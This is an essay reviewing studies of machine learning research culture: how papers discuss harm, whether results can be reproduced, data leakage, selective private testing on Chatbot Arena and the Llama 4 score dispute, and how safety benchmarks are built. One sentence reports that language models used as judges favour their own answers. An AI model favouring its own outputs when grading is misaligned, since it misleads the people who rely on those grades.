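Birhane and colleagues took more than a year to read 100 papers closely. The later studies closest to a replication cover far more papers and use software to read them.

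*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) applied ten categories of research values to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences, resolving disagreements by discussion, and the group then built lists of words that signal each value. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1 when tested on sentences set aside for that purpose. F1 combines the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Birhane and colleagues had also tried such methods and warned that they favour values that are easy to spot.

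Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, much as the hand-coded papers had. But performance was also prominent in abstracts from computer architecture and operating systems. Machine learning researchers' emphasis on performance may therefore come less from their field's early history than from computer science in general.

Strauss and colleagues asked whether safety research looks at AI systems once people are using them. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The classification ran in stages:

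1. A keyword search kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust". This removed about half.
2. A language model judged whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
3. A language model read the title and abstract again and put each paper into exactly one of eight categories, with a reason for its choice.

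Companies increasingly concentrated their research in two of the categories, alignment and testing, which mostly concern models before release. Universities produced most of the research on bias. Two language models estimated that only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantially with systems in use.

The best-known result comes from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Strauss and colleagues searched for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements by models. These subjects appeared in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578), with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

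These figures are probably too low. The medical search terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about diagnosing patients could contain none of them. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect papers from Meta's website and that a very widely cited OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions seems to be missing. They also left out system cards. They assigned each paper to only one category, which put several studies of flattery and persuasion by chatbots under alignment. They do not report how often human readers agreed with the language model, and they name the model inconsistently.

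The right percentage is also unclear, since much research on generative AI is about making models train faster. Comparing companies with universities is more informative. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap in company research partly to commercial incentives, because a company has reason not to publicise its product's faults, and partly to a school of thought that locates the danger in the model itself. Yet university researchers, who have no product to protect, reached only 6%. Their obstacle is that the companies hold the records of what users do. Companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. The shortage of research on deployed systems may come from commercial incentives at companies and a lack of data at universities, with old habits contributing little.

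*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers the longest period, with 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024. Two assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by whether they expressed a social or ethical concern, and one author broke ties. A classifier trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.93. A language model then extracted each paper's main research question, and the classifier labelled it. About 12% of the questions concerned society, and the proportion rose and fell without a clear trend.

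If researchers choose their questions according to the stakes, the proportion should have risen over those years. But the measure is crude. It counts a paper on detecting hate speech or reading medical scans as societal even if its authors never consider what happens when the program is wrong, and it does not record whether they take a favourable or critical view. The content of the societal work could therefore have changed while the proportion stayed level. Markus and colleagues found that teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars (but no natural scientists) fell from 26% to 4%.

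### What silence about harm can mean

All these studies measure text, but the claim about inherited habits concerns what researchers value and do. Authors write conference papers to get past reviewers. Birhane and colleagues accept this and argue that papers show what authors believe the community values. That is reasonable, but it means the 98% of papers that don't mention harm reflect what authors expected reviewers to reward. Their private concerns could have been quite different. The NeurIPS rule supports this reading, since the same community wrote about harm as soon as reviewers began to look for it. The pressure to persuade may also be growing. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, and rose more slowly in preprints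 outside machine learning.

Highly cited papers are also an unrepresentative sample. Everyone who applies a general method cites it, while a study of one hospital's patients attracts fewer citations, so the top 100 will contain few papers about a particular use. Theory papers opted out of the NeurIPS statement more than ten times as often as applied papers, which suggests that a sample with more applied work would have discussed harm and use more often. Such discussion would probably still have been rare, since Wagstaff examined nearly all the papers from one conference and found only one that interpreted its results for the field they came from.

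The best defence of authors who don't discuss harm is division of labour. Somebody who proves a theorem about optimisation cannot know whether it will be used in a hospital or a missile, and others are better placed to study that. Prunkl and colleagues argue that nobody would ask ethicists to add a statement on whether their idea of fairness is computationally feasible. NeurIPS takes a similar view in its current guidance, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026). It expects many papers to be foundational and "not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments", but asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use.

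This defence is reasonable for theorems but not for face-swapping. It also depends on someone else doing the remaining work and getting credit for it. Wagstaff complained that the leading conferences would publish new algorithms but seldom the work of choosing a worthwhile problem or putting the results to use. If that is still true, researchers who leave harm for others to address are relying on work that the field barely rewards.

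Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they followed a practice, but the public ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues studied include one clear explanation. A reviewer objected to a paper's use of 80 Million Tiny Images, a photograph collection that its creators had withdrawn. The researchers agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. An ethics reviewer of a different paper defended its use of two other questionable datasets, saying they were reasonably well established and that the question should not fall on a single set of authors.

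## Reproducibility studies: can published results be repeated?

Researchers who use a dataset from an earlier paper usually also use the paper's results as the baseline to beat. Checking those results requires repeating the work, which raises three separate questions: whether the original team shared its code and data, whether the code runs, and whether the paper's conclusion holds.

Some papers fail at each stage of checking, though people often assume that a paper that passes one stage will pass the next. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Collberg and Proebsting examined 601 computer science papers and could execute the code for only 48.3%. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study of 18 algorithms from leading conferences, of which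 only seven were reproducible. Simple rules of thumb could beat six of those seven, so the methods in those six papers were not much of an advance, even though their scores were right.

### Early attempts to repeat results

Edward Raff spent six years trying to reproduce published papers by writing programs from their descriptions. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyses 255 of these attempts, all made without looking at the authors' code, on papers from 1984 to 2017. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met this standard.

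The success rate did not depend on the year of publication. Raff remarks that either there is no reproducibility crisis or there has been one for decades. Papers whose authors had released code were not significantly more likely to be reproduced, which suggests that such authors do not describe their methods any more clearly than others. The best predictor of success was readability, which Raff measured by how many readings he needed to finish an implementation. This is partly circular, since a paper that is hard to implement will get more readings. The sample also reflects one person's interests.

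In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the original code where it was available. They chose 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight that needed unobtainable data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. Poorly described data was a major obstacle, while messy or incomplete code hardly mattered. They failed with every paper whose dataset did not match the version online.

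Gundersen and colleagues used "reproduced" loosely. One of the six reproduced papers counted because of a single experiment out of ten, and the team did not finish all the experiments for any of the seven papers they tested. For the one paper they failed to reproduce, they had the code and data and completed about three-quarters of the 31 experiments, but none of the results agreed with the published ones.

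### Leakage

Code can also run perfectly, and print exactly the published score, when the score is wrong. A common cause is leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, group its many forms under three headings:

- Test data influence the training, for example because the same record appears in both sets.
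- The model uses a variable that gives the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data do not represent the cases that the claim is about. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but tested its model on people who were also in the training data.

Their main example comes from political science. Muchlinski and colleagues claimed in 2016 that random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil wars far better than logistic regression. But over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, as Kapoor and Narayanan found when they went through the data for an earlier version of their study (2022). Muchlinski and colleagues had filled the gaps with estimates, and the leak happened like this:

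1. They put the training and test rows in one table, including the column that recorded whether war had broken out.
2. A program filled each gap with a value typical of similar rows. It used the war column to help decide which rows were similar.
3. Test rows with a war therefore tended to receive values typical of training rows with a war.
4. The random forest learned from the training rows that such values go with war.
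5. It then found the same values in the test rows and "predicted" the wars, although the values had come partly from the answers.

When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using the training rows alone, the random forest did no better than logistic regression.

They looked for errors in 12 papers on civil war that had shared complete code and data. Four had leakage. These four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones that claimed a large advantage for the more complex methods. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski's paper had missed the leak, and one of them also had leakage.

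By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's list, on a Princeton University web page, covered 648 papers in 30 fields that were affected by errors. They compiled it from reviews that had found errors, so it does not give a failure rate. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the papers. The counts also depend on judgement. The 2022 version included all 62 papers from a review of radiology, and the list now includes 16 of them.

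Most of these papers are by scientists in other fields who had adopted machine learning as a tool. In the DARPA contests, a neutral agency held the test set, so competitors could not leak it into their training, whereas a political scientist usually has the whole dataset from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the common task framework as a remedy where it is possible, but warn that it can lead people to care only about accuracy. So these errors come less from machine learning's competitive habits than from using its methods without the safeguards that went with them.

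### Sharing from 2014 to 2024

The largest study of reproducibility covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Coakley and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text of each one. They excluded theoretical work, which left 52,328 papers, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each:

- Does it give the algorithm in pseudocode, an outline halfway between prose and a program?
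- Does it link to the code?
- Does it use a public dataset?
- Does it say how the authors divided the data for training and testing?
- Does it name the hardware?
- Does it name the software and its versions?
- Does it describe the experimental settings?

The researchers labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand to check the model's answers. The model's F1 scores were above 0.9 on most questions and around 0.8 on the worst.

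From 2014 to 2024, the proportion of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the proportion with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The proportion that answered at least five of the seven questions rose from 8% to 43%. Papers with a company author were at first less thorough than purely academic ones, but overtook them in 2018. Coakley and colleagues suggest that selection may explain this, since companies now account for a smaller share of papers and may publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

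Conferences had meanwhile introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. If the checklists worked, the yearly improvement should have sped up afterwards. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after for each question at each conference, and found a faster rise in only 15 of 35 comparisons. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it. The clear exception was the share of NeurIPS papers that named their hardware, which grew by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 after it.

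The test is weak because ICML's "after" period is only two years, ICLR never asked for more than an optional statement, and a rate already near 100% has little room to rise. Conferences had also been encouraging reproducibility in other ways since at least 2017, when ICML held a workshop on it. Still, most of the improvement clearly began before the checklists. Naming the hardware takes one sentence, so it is not surprising that authors started doing it when asked.

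This is a large change for a field whose culture supposedly resists change, and it happened without an accident to prompt it. But it strengthened an existing habit, so it does not show that researchers would as readily give up a habit they like.

### The estimate that 64% of results are reproducible

Coakley and colleagues went on to estimate how many of the papers other researchers could reproduce. They did not test any. They took the success rates from the 22 papers that Gundersen's team had attempted, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone, and applied them to their own counts. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% used open data without sharing code. Papers without open data count as zero:

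0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

(It is a coincidence that the answer matches the share of papers with code and data.) The same sum for 2014 gives 28%.

The 86% rate is based on six successes in seven papers. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 97%, and the interval for five out of 15 is about 15% to 58%. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% using the low ends of both intervals and 78% using the high ends. Counting only full successes (five of the seven papers and one of the 15), it would be about 48%. The papers behind these rates were also very highly cited and at least eight years older than the 2024 papers.

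Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, but say they know of no better source. The direction of change is much more certain than the figure itself, because the estimate rises whenever shared code is assumed to help substantially.

### Links and working code

A link in a paper may lead nowhere. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, followed the links in some 55,000 papers from 2021 to 2025. A language model picked out the link most likely to hold a paper's code, a program tried to download what was there, and the model then looked for working parts. For the 4,035 NeurIPS papers from 2024 that they obtained, their counts work out as follows:

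| What they found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A link that seemed to lead to code | 86% |
| Files that they could download | 65% |
| Code for training or testing the model | 51% |
| The trained model's parameters | 21% |

The 86% figure is probably too high. The number of NeurIPS papers without any link fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, most likely because authors now have to include the conference's checklist, which contains links, in the paper. The language model may have counted some of these as links to code. The code promised in many papers is also missing. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention repositories that have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more.

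This explains much of the gap between the two studies. Coakley's team counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, while Hicsonmez's team looked at what the link led to. Hicsonmez's team also covered two computer vision conferences instead of AAAI and IJCAI, and kept theoretical papers in the total, which lowers the percentage. Their check on the language model was weaker. They adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human readers on 100 papers, but do not report testing it on a separate set of papers, which would show whether the agreement held beyond those 100.

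Hicsonmez and colleagues write that code sharing fell markedly at every conference in 2025. Their own counts show something milder. These are the percentages of papers with code for training or testing:

| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | not held | 41% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 31% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
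| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |

Sharing dropped sharply only at ICCV and has levelled off at around half of all papers at the other four conferences. The share of NeurIPS papers that released trained parameters fell from 21% to 17% in a year. Without these parameters, a reader may have to pay to repeat the whole training run.

### The case for openness

David Donoho calls machine learning's combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility". Ben Recht, who compared deep learning to alchemy in 2017, has also defended this way of working. The idea is that when the data, code and scoring rule are all public, a stranger can rerun a result without writing to the original authors or guessing what they did, then change one part and see at once whether the score improves. Somebody else then starts from that version.

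The reproducibility studies largely support keeping the habit of openness, whatever its origins. Gundersen's team had far more success reproducing results with code than without it, even when the code was messy. The errors in the civil war papers came to light only because the researchers had shared everything, and political scientists who kept their data private escaped the same scrutiny. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code have, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it, though this may be because well-known groups share more.

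But easy copying also spreads mistakes. Two of the four flawed papers on civil war went wrong by reusing a dataset in which someone had already filled in the missing values. The system is also more fragile than it looks. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and to tables of benchmark results, joined Facebook in 2019 with a promise to stay neutral, open and free. It disappeared in mid-2025, and López-Moreno and colleagues say some of its records are not fully recoverable.

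### Repeatable results and safety in use

Rerunning a paper's code can show that the same test gives the same score, but not that the test resembles real use. The neural network from the pneumonia project would probably have passed this check easily, and would presumably still have rated asthmatics as low-risk.

Leakage matters more directly because it makes a model look better than it will be in use. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that it has inflated performance estimates even for models that predict child maltreatment. They also report that the usual advice to companies for catching leakage is to deploy a model on a small scale and see how it does. This is sensible for film recommendations, where a failure does very little harm, but in child protection it means finding the error through harm to families.

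Shared code lets outsiders look for dangerous behaviour that the authors missed, but few people look. In 2019, NeurIPS ran a challenge that invited researchers to reproduce its papers, and it covered 173 of the 1,427 accepted. Sharing has improved mainly in conference papers, while the public mostly uses commercial products. Gundersen and colleagues worry that experiments on companies' language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because outsiders have neither the code nor the training data.

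### Research by AI agents

AI agents now carry out research projects, and their results need checking too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

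Two papers are a very small sample, and the models are improving quickly, but getting code to run was not the agents' weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations of such agents use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can draw a sound conclusion from its own experiments.

Agents could also take over the tedious work of repeating published results. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Paper2Code, a 2025 system that writes a program from a paper's text alone and replicates about 45% of the work on a public benchmark. This figure is not directly comparable with Raff's 63.5%, but Raff's attempts took six years. If agents make such checks quick and easy, conferences could require them for every paper, although people would still have to check the agents' reports.

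## Experiments on leaderboards: how far rankings can be trusted

The best of several scores can be too high through luck alone, as with Baidu's many submissions to ImageNet. Rerunning a model can confirm its score, but it can't show how many other models its makers tried first.

### Picking the best of several attempts

Suppose a company has ten equally good models, and a test measures each one's true level plus random noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high. Each model has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half. So the top score has about an even chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 too high. With two models, the top score is on average 0.56 standard deviations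 too high, and with 50 it is 2.25.

All of that excess is luck, and it would disappear if the company tested the winner again on fresh examples. But if the ten models really do differ in quality, the top scorer is probably one of the better ones, and most of its lead may survive a second test. The main dispute about today's best-known leaderboard is over how much of the gain from repeated attempts is luck.

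### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

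A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and puts them on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through common opponents.

This works well if the questions stay much the same, as the rules of chess do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. Most older models dropped out of the voting over the same years. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, so their ratings came mostly from older questions.

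### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, said that one of them, Maverick, had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (LMArena was the site's name at the time, and Elo is a rating system from chess). The score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model from the one that earned the score. Meta disclosed this with the word "experimental", but many readers missed it.

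Arena responded within days, in a statement of 8 April quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked version was customised to please human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the customised version gave longer, more engaging answers, while the public one was more concise and used fewer emojis. When Arena ranked the public version, it placed below several older models.

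Yann LeCun, who had kept the MNIST leaderboard in the 1990s, was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 4. When he left to found a start-up, he told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He also said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, no single model earned all the published scores. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to match the results, according to a Particle.news summary, *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences could explain some uneven results elsewhere, but not the Arena score, which Meta credited to a separate version in its own announcement.

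### Private testing

Singh and colleagues published their audit later that month. They had noticed that companies were testing unreleased models on Arena under code names such as "kronus" and "goblin". Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,800 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. The method is approximate because models' answers about their origins can be wrong. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT.

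A company could see its results privately and withdraw any variant, and Arena published no scores for unreleased variants. So nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell whether the model that scored 1417 was the best of 27 or one of the first Meta tried.

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues drew scores for simulated variants from a normal distribution centred on 1200 points and recorded the highest in each batch. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their main findings, but 50 points for 20 in an appendix to the revised paper. Both figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary. By the arithmetic above, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65, while gaining 50 points from 20 requires about 27. The simulation illustrates how the advantage arises, but it can't establish how large it was on Arena.

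"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live experiment from March 2025, in which the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

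Eight of the 13 researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared less often than its rivals.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the live experiment left out the margins of error. These were ±27 points for one copy of the model and about ±20 for the other, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it also means ordinary noise can move a model four places, and few people who quote a ranking mention the margin.

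In the operators' own simulation with real Arena data, the best of 50 identical entries gained about 11 points by chance when each had 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The noise at 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 should gain about 14 points and the best of ten about 10. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of contests. The expected inflation shrinks as people vote on the released model, falling by half after 3,000 new votes are added to the original 3,000.

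In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators make the more basic objection that the 100-point simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. They argue that helping a company find its best model "is part of a benchmark's job". On the statistics, their argument is stronger. If ten variants had true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each got 3,000 votes, the winner would score about 32 points above the average variant, and about 29 of those points would reflect real differences rather than luck.

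But the real part of the improvement is skill at winning Arena votes, which need not make a model better at anything else. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how human voters would respond. It is still good evidence that training a model on one kind of question can greatly raise its score on those questions without improving it more broadly.

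A developer can collect the questions that Arena users put to its models and use them as practice material, but companies had very unequal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January. But it also promised to state the rule on variants explicitly in a future version of its policy, which suggests that the existing version had not made it clear, so some developers probably never knew they could ask to enter several.

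### What Arena changed

Since 18 September 2025, a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This addresses scores inflated by luck. By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required a company that wanted a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions were identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

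Singh and colleagues' two most important recommendations were to publish the score of every model variant and to limit how many a company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows a company to test several variants and receive the results privately.

In 2025, Willison complained that the leaderboard operators' first response did not address the withheld scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a company was doing. If a company privately tested thirty variants and all of them scored poorly, outsiders would learn something about its research from those scores. Under DARPA's rules, the company could not have kept such failures private.

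### Why rankings held up on ImageNet

The best evidence that leaderboard rankings can be trusted comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for years, and many suspected that the progress was partly illusory. Ben Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models scored noticeably lower on the new images but largely kept their ranking.

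The scores more likely fell because the new images were somewhat harder for every model. If years of competition had merely fitted models to the old test images, as suspected, the newest models, which had benefited most from that competition, should have lost the most ground, but they didn't.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt uses this pattern to defend benchmarks. A model's score depends partly on the quirks and difficulty of the test images. When two models are tested on the same images, much of that effect is common to both and cancels in the comparison, so their ranking can hold on other images even if their scores change. Hardt mentions that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny and show only things like frogs and trucks. Hardt therefore values benchmarks mainly for reliable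 rankings, and anyone who wants to know how often a model will fail in a particular hospital needs other evidence.

This defence explains what benchmarks got right better than it explains why. Hardt attributes much of their success to luck, but it also helped that the gaps between rival methods were often large. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was far too wide for chance to have reversed the order. Arena's leading models are often only a few points apart, so their exact order is much less reliable.

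### Models trained on the internet

Hardt's argument depends on all competitors having trained on the same data, as teams in the ImageNet contest did with its labelled images. Companies train language models on huge collections of web pages that differ from company to company, and outsiders don't know what is in them. A weaker model can then rank above a stronger one because its training data included more material resembling the test, much as the copies trained on Arena conversations did better on Arena questions.

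Hardt's remedy is to give each model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. This is practical for open-weight models but harder when a company doesn't release a model's parameters. The training also changes the model, so the result measures how well the model can learn the task rather than how the released version behaves.

Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which causes a problem known from voting theory. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses to it on the third. With only these two models, A wins. Now add two weak models that trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's places are now first, first and fourth, while B's are second, second and first, so B wins even though neither model has changed.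 Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

A third difficulty is that models are becoming too capable for people to grade easily. Companies can use other models as judges, but these judges favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this with a small number of human judgements. But Hardt says when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

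So the ImageNet result does not automatically carry over, but it still gives some reason to trust a large lead that appears on several unrelated tests, especially on questions written after the models were trained.

### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

*The Trust Paradox* reports on interviews with eight computer scientists, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven knew that companies could tune models to fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned Llama 4. Some still used leaderboards to narrow their options before trying a few models themselves. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

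The study describes all eight interviewees as distrusting leaderboards while continuing to use them, but its chart shows this attitude in only six. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, so some of their opinions may have formed during it, when the researcher showed them examples. That possibility also weakens the finding that all eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests.

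All three researchers in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the highest-scoring ones. One called it "a tradition". The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure, although they could look at the same leaderboards. Three people are far too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits an inherited habit, since language processing was among the first fields to organise itself around shared tests. Researchers still have a good reason to follow the tradition, because a new method is hard to judge without comparing it to the best existing one.

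### Old habit and commercial stakes

Before anyone sold chatbots, researchers were already reporting only their best attempt and treating small differences in score as progress. Academics with nothing to sell still face pressure to do the same. *Position*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, asks reviewers not to reject work mainly because it sets no new record.

Commercial stakes better explain the scale of private testing and the decision to advertise a score from a model that customers could not get. Hardt notes that technology executives now cite benchmark results to shareholders. Singh and colleagues found no academic labs testing private variants, though academics also have fewer variants to test and may not have known they could test privately.

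Money cannot fully explain why teams report results selectively. The teams in DARPA's contests were competing for grants, but they had less room to choose their results because a neutral agency reported every score. Later leaderboards kept the competition but dropped much of that discipline. ImageNet's organisers at least enforced a submission limit against Baidu, whereas Arena's policy lets a company test as many unreleased variants as Arena's system can handle.

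## Reviews and interviews on safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks work much like benchmarks of ability. A researcher writes a set of prompts, runs a model on them and reports one number, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refused. Other researchers then try to raise that number. A model can score well on such a benchmark and still have the rare failures that matter most for safety.

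### Faults in 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks to find out how researchers measure safety in practice. The team searched the leading conferences and a preprint server for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark and read the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks, they learned nothing new about method from further batches, but they continued to 210 to make sure. One researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

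| What the benchmark does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, with prompts or triggers fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Uses a pass/fail rate as its main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
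| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Reading until nothing new turns up works well for finding every kind of fault, but not for measuring how common each one is. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as trends. They also define safety broadly enough to include fairness and privacy, so the table covers much more than research on dangerous AI.

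The first row is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a benchmark is a fixed test and people can mostly write tests only for risks they have thought of. Another 33 benchmarks searched for new forms of familiar risks, for example by having a program keep rewording a prompt until the model failed. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, one by having a language model write the tests and the other by letting several models interact. Yu and colleagues reasonably want more work of this kind, but much of it would not be benchmarking in the usual sense.

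The pass/fail row is better evidence of an inherited habit. A pass rate treats every failure as equal, as word accuracy did in DARPA's speech contests, so a model that insults a user once scores the same as a model that explains once how to make a nerve agent. Safety researchers can't defend this by saying that errors are harmless, since their field exists because some aren't. They can argue instead that pass rates are easy to compute and understand, and that severity is hard to grade. Of the 36 benchmarks that tried to grade it, 22 relied on their authors' judgement or a language model's, or gave no reason.

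### Turning a score into a risk

Engineers usually describe a risk by how likely an event is and how bad it would be. A benchmark's failure rate covers only part of the first, because it ignores how often people make the request in question. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

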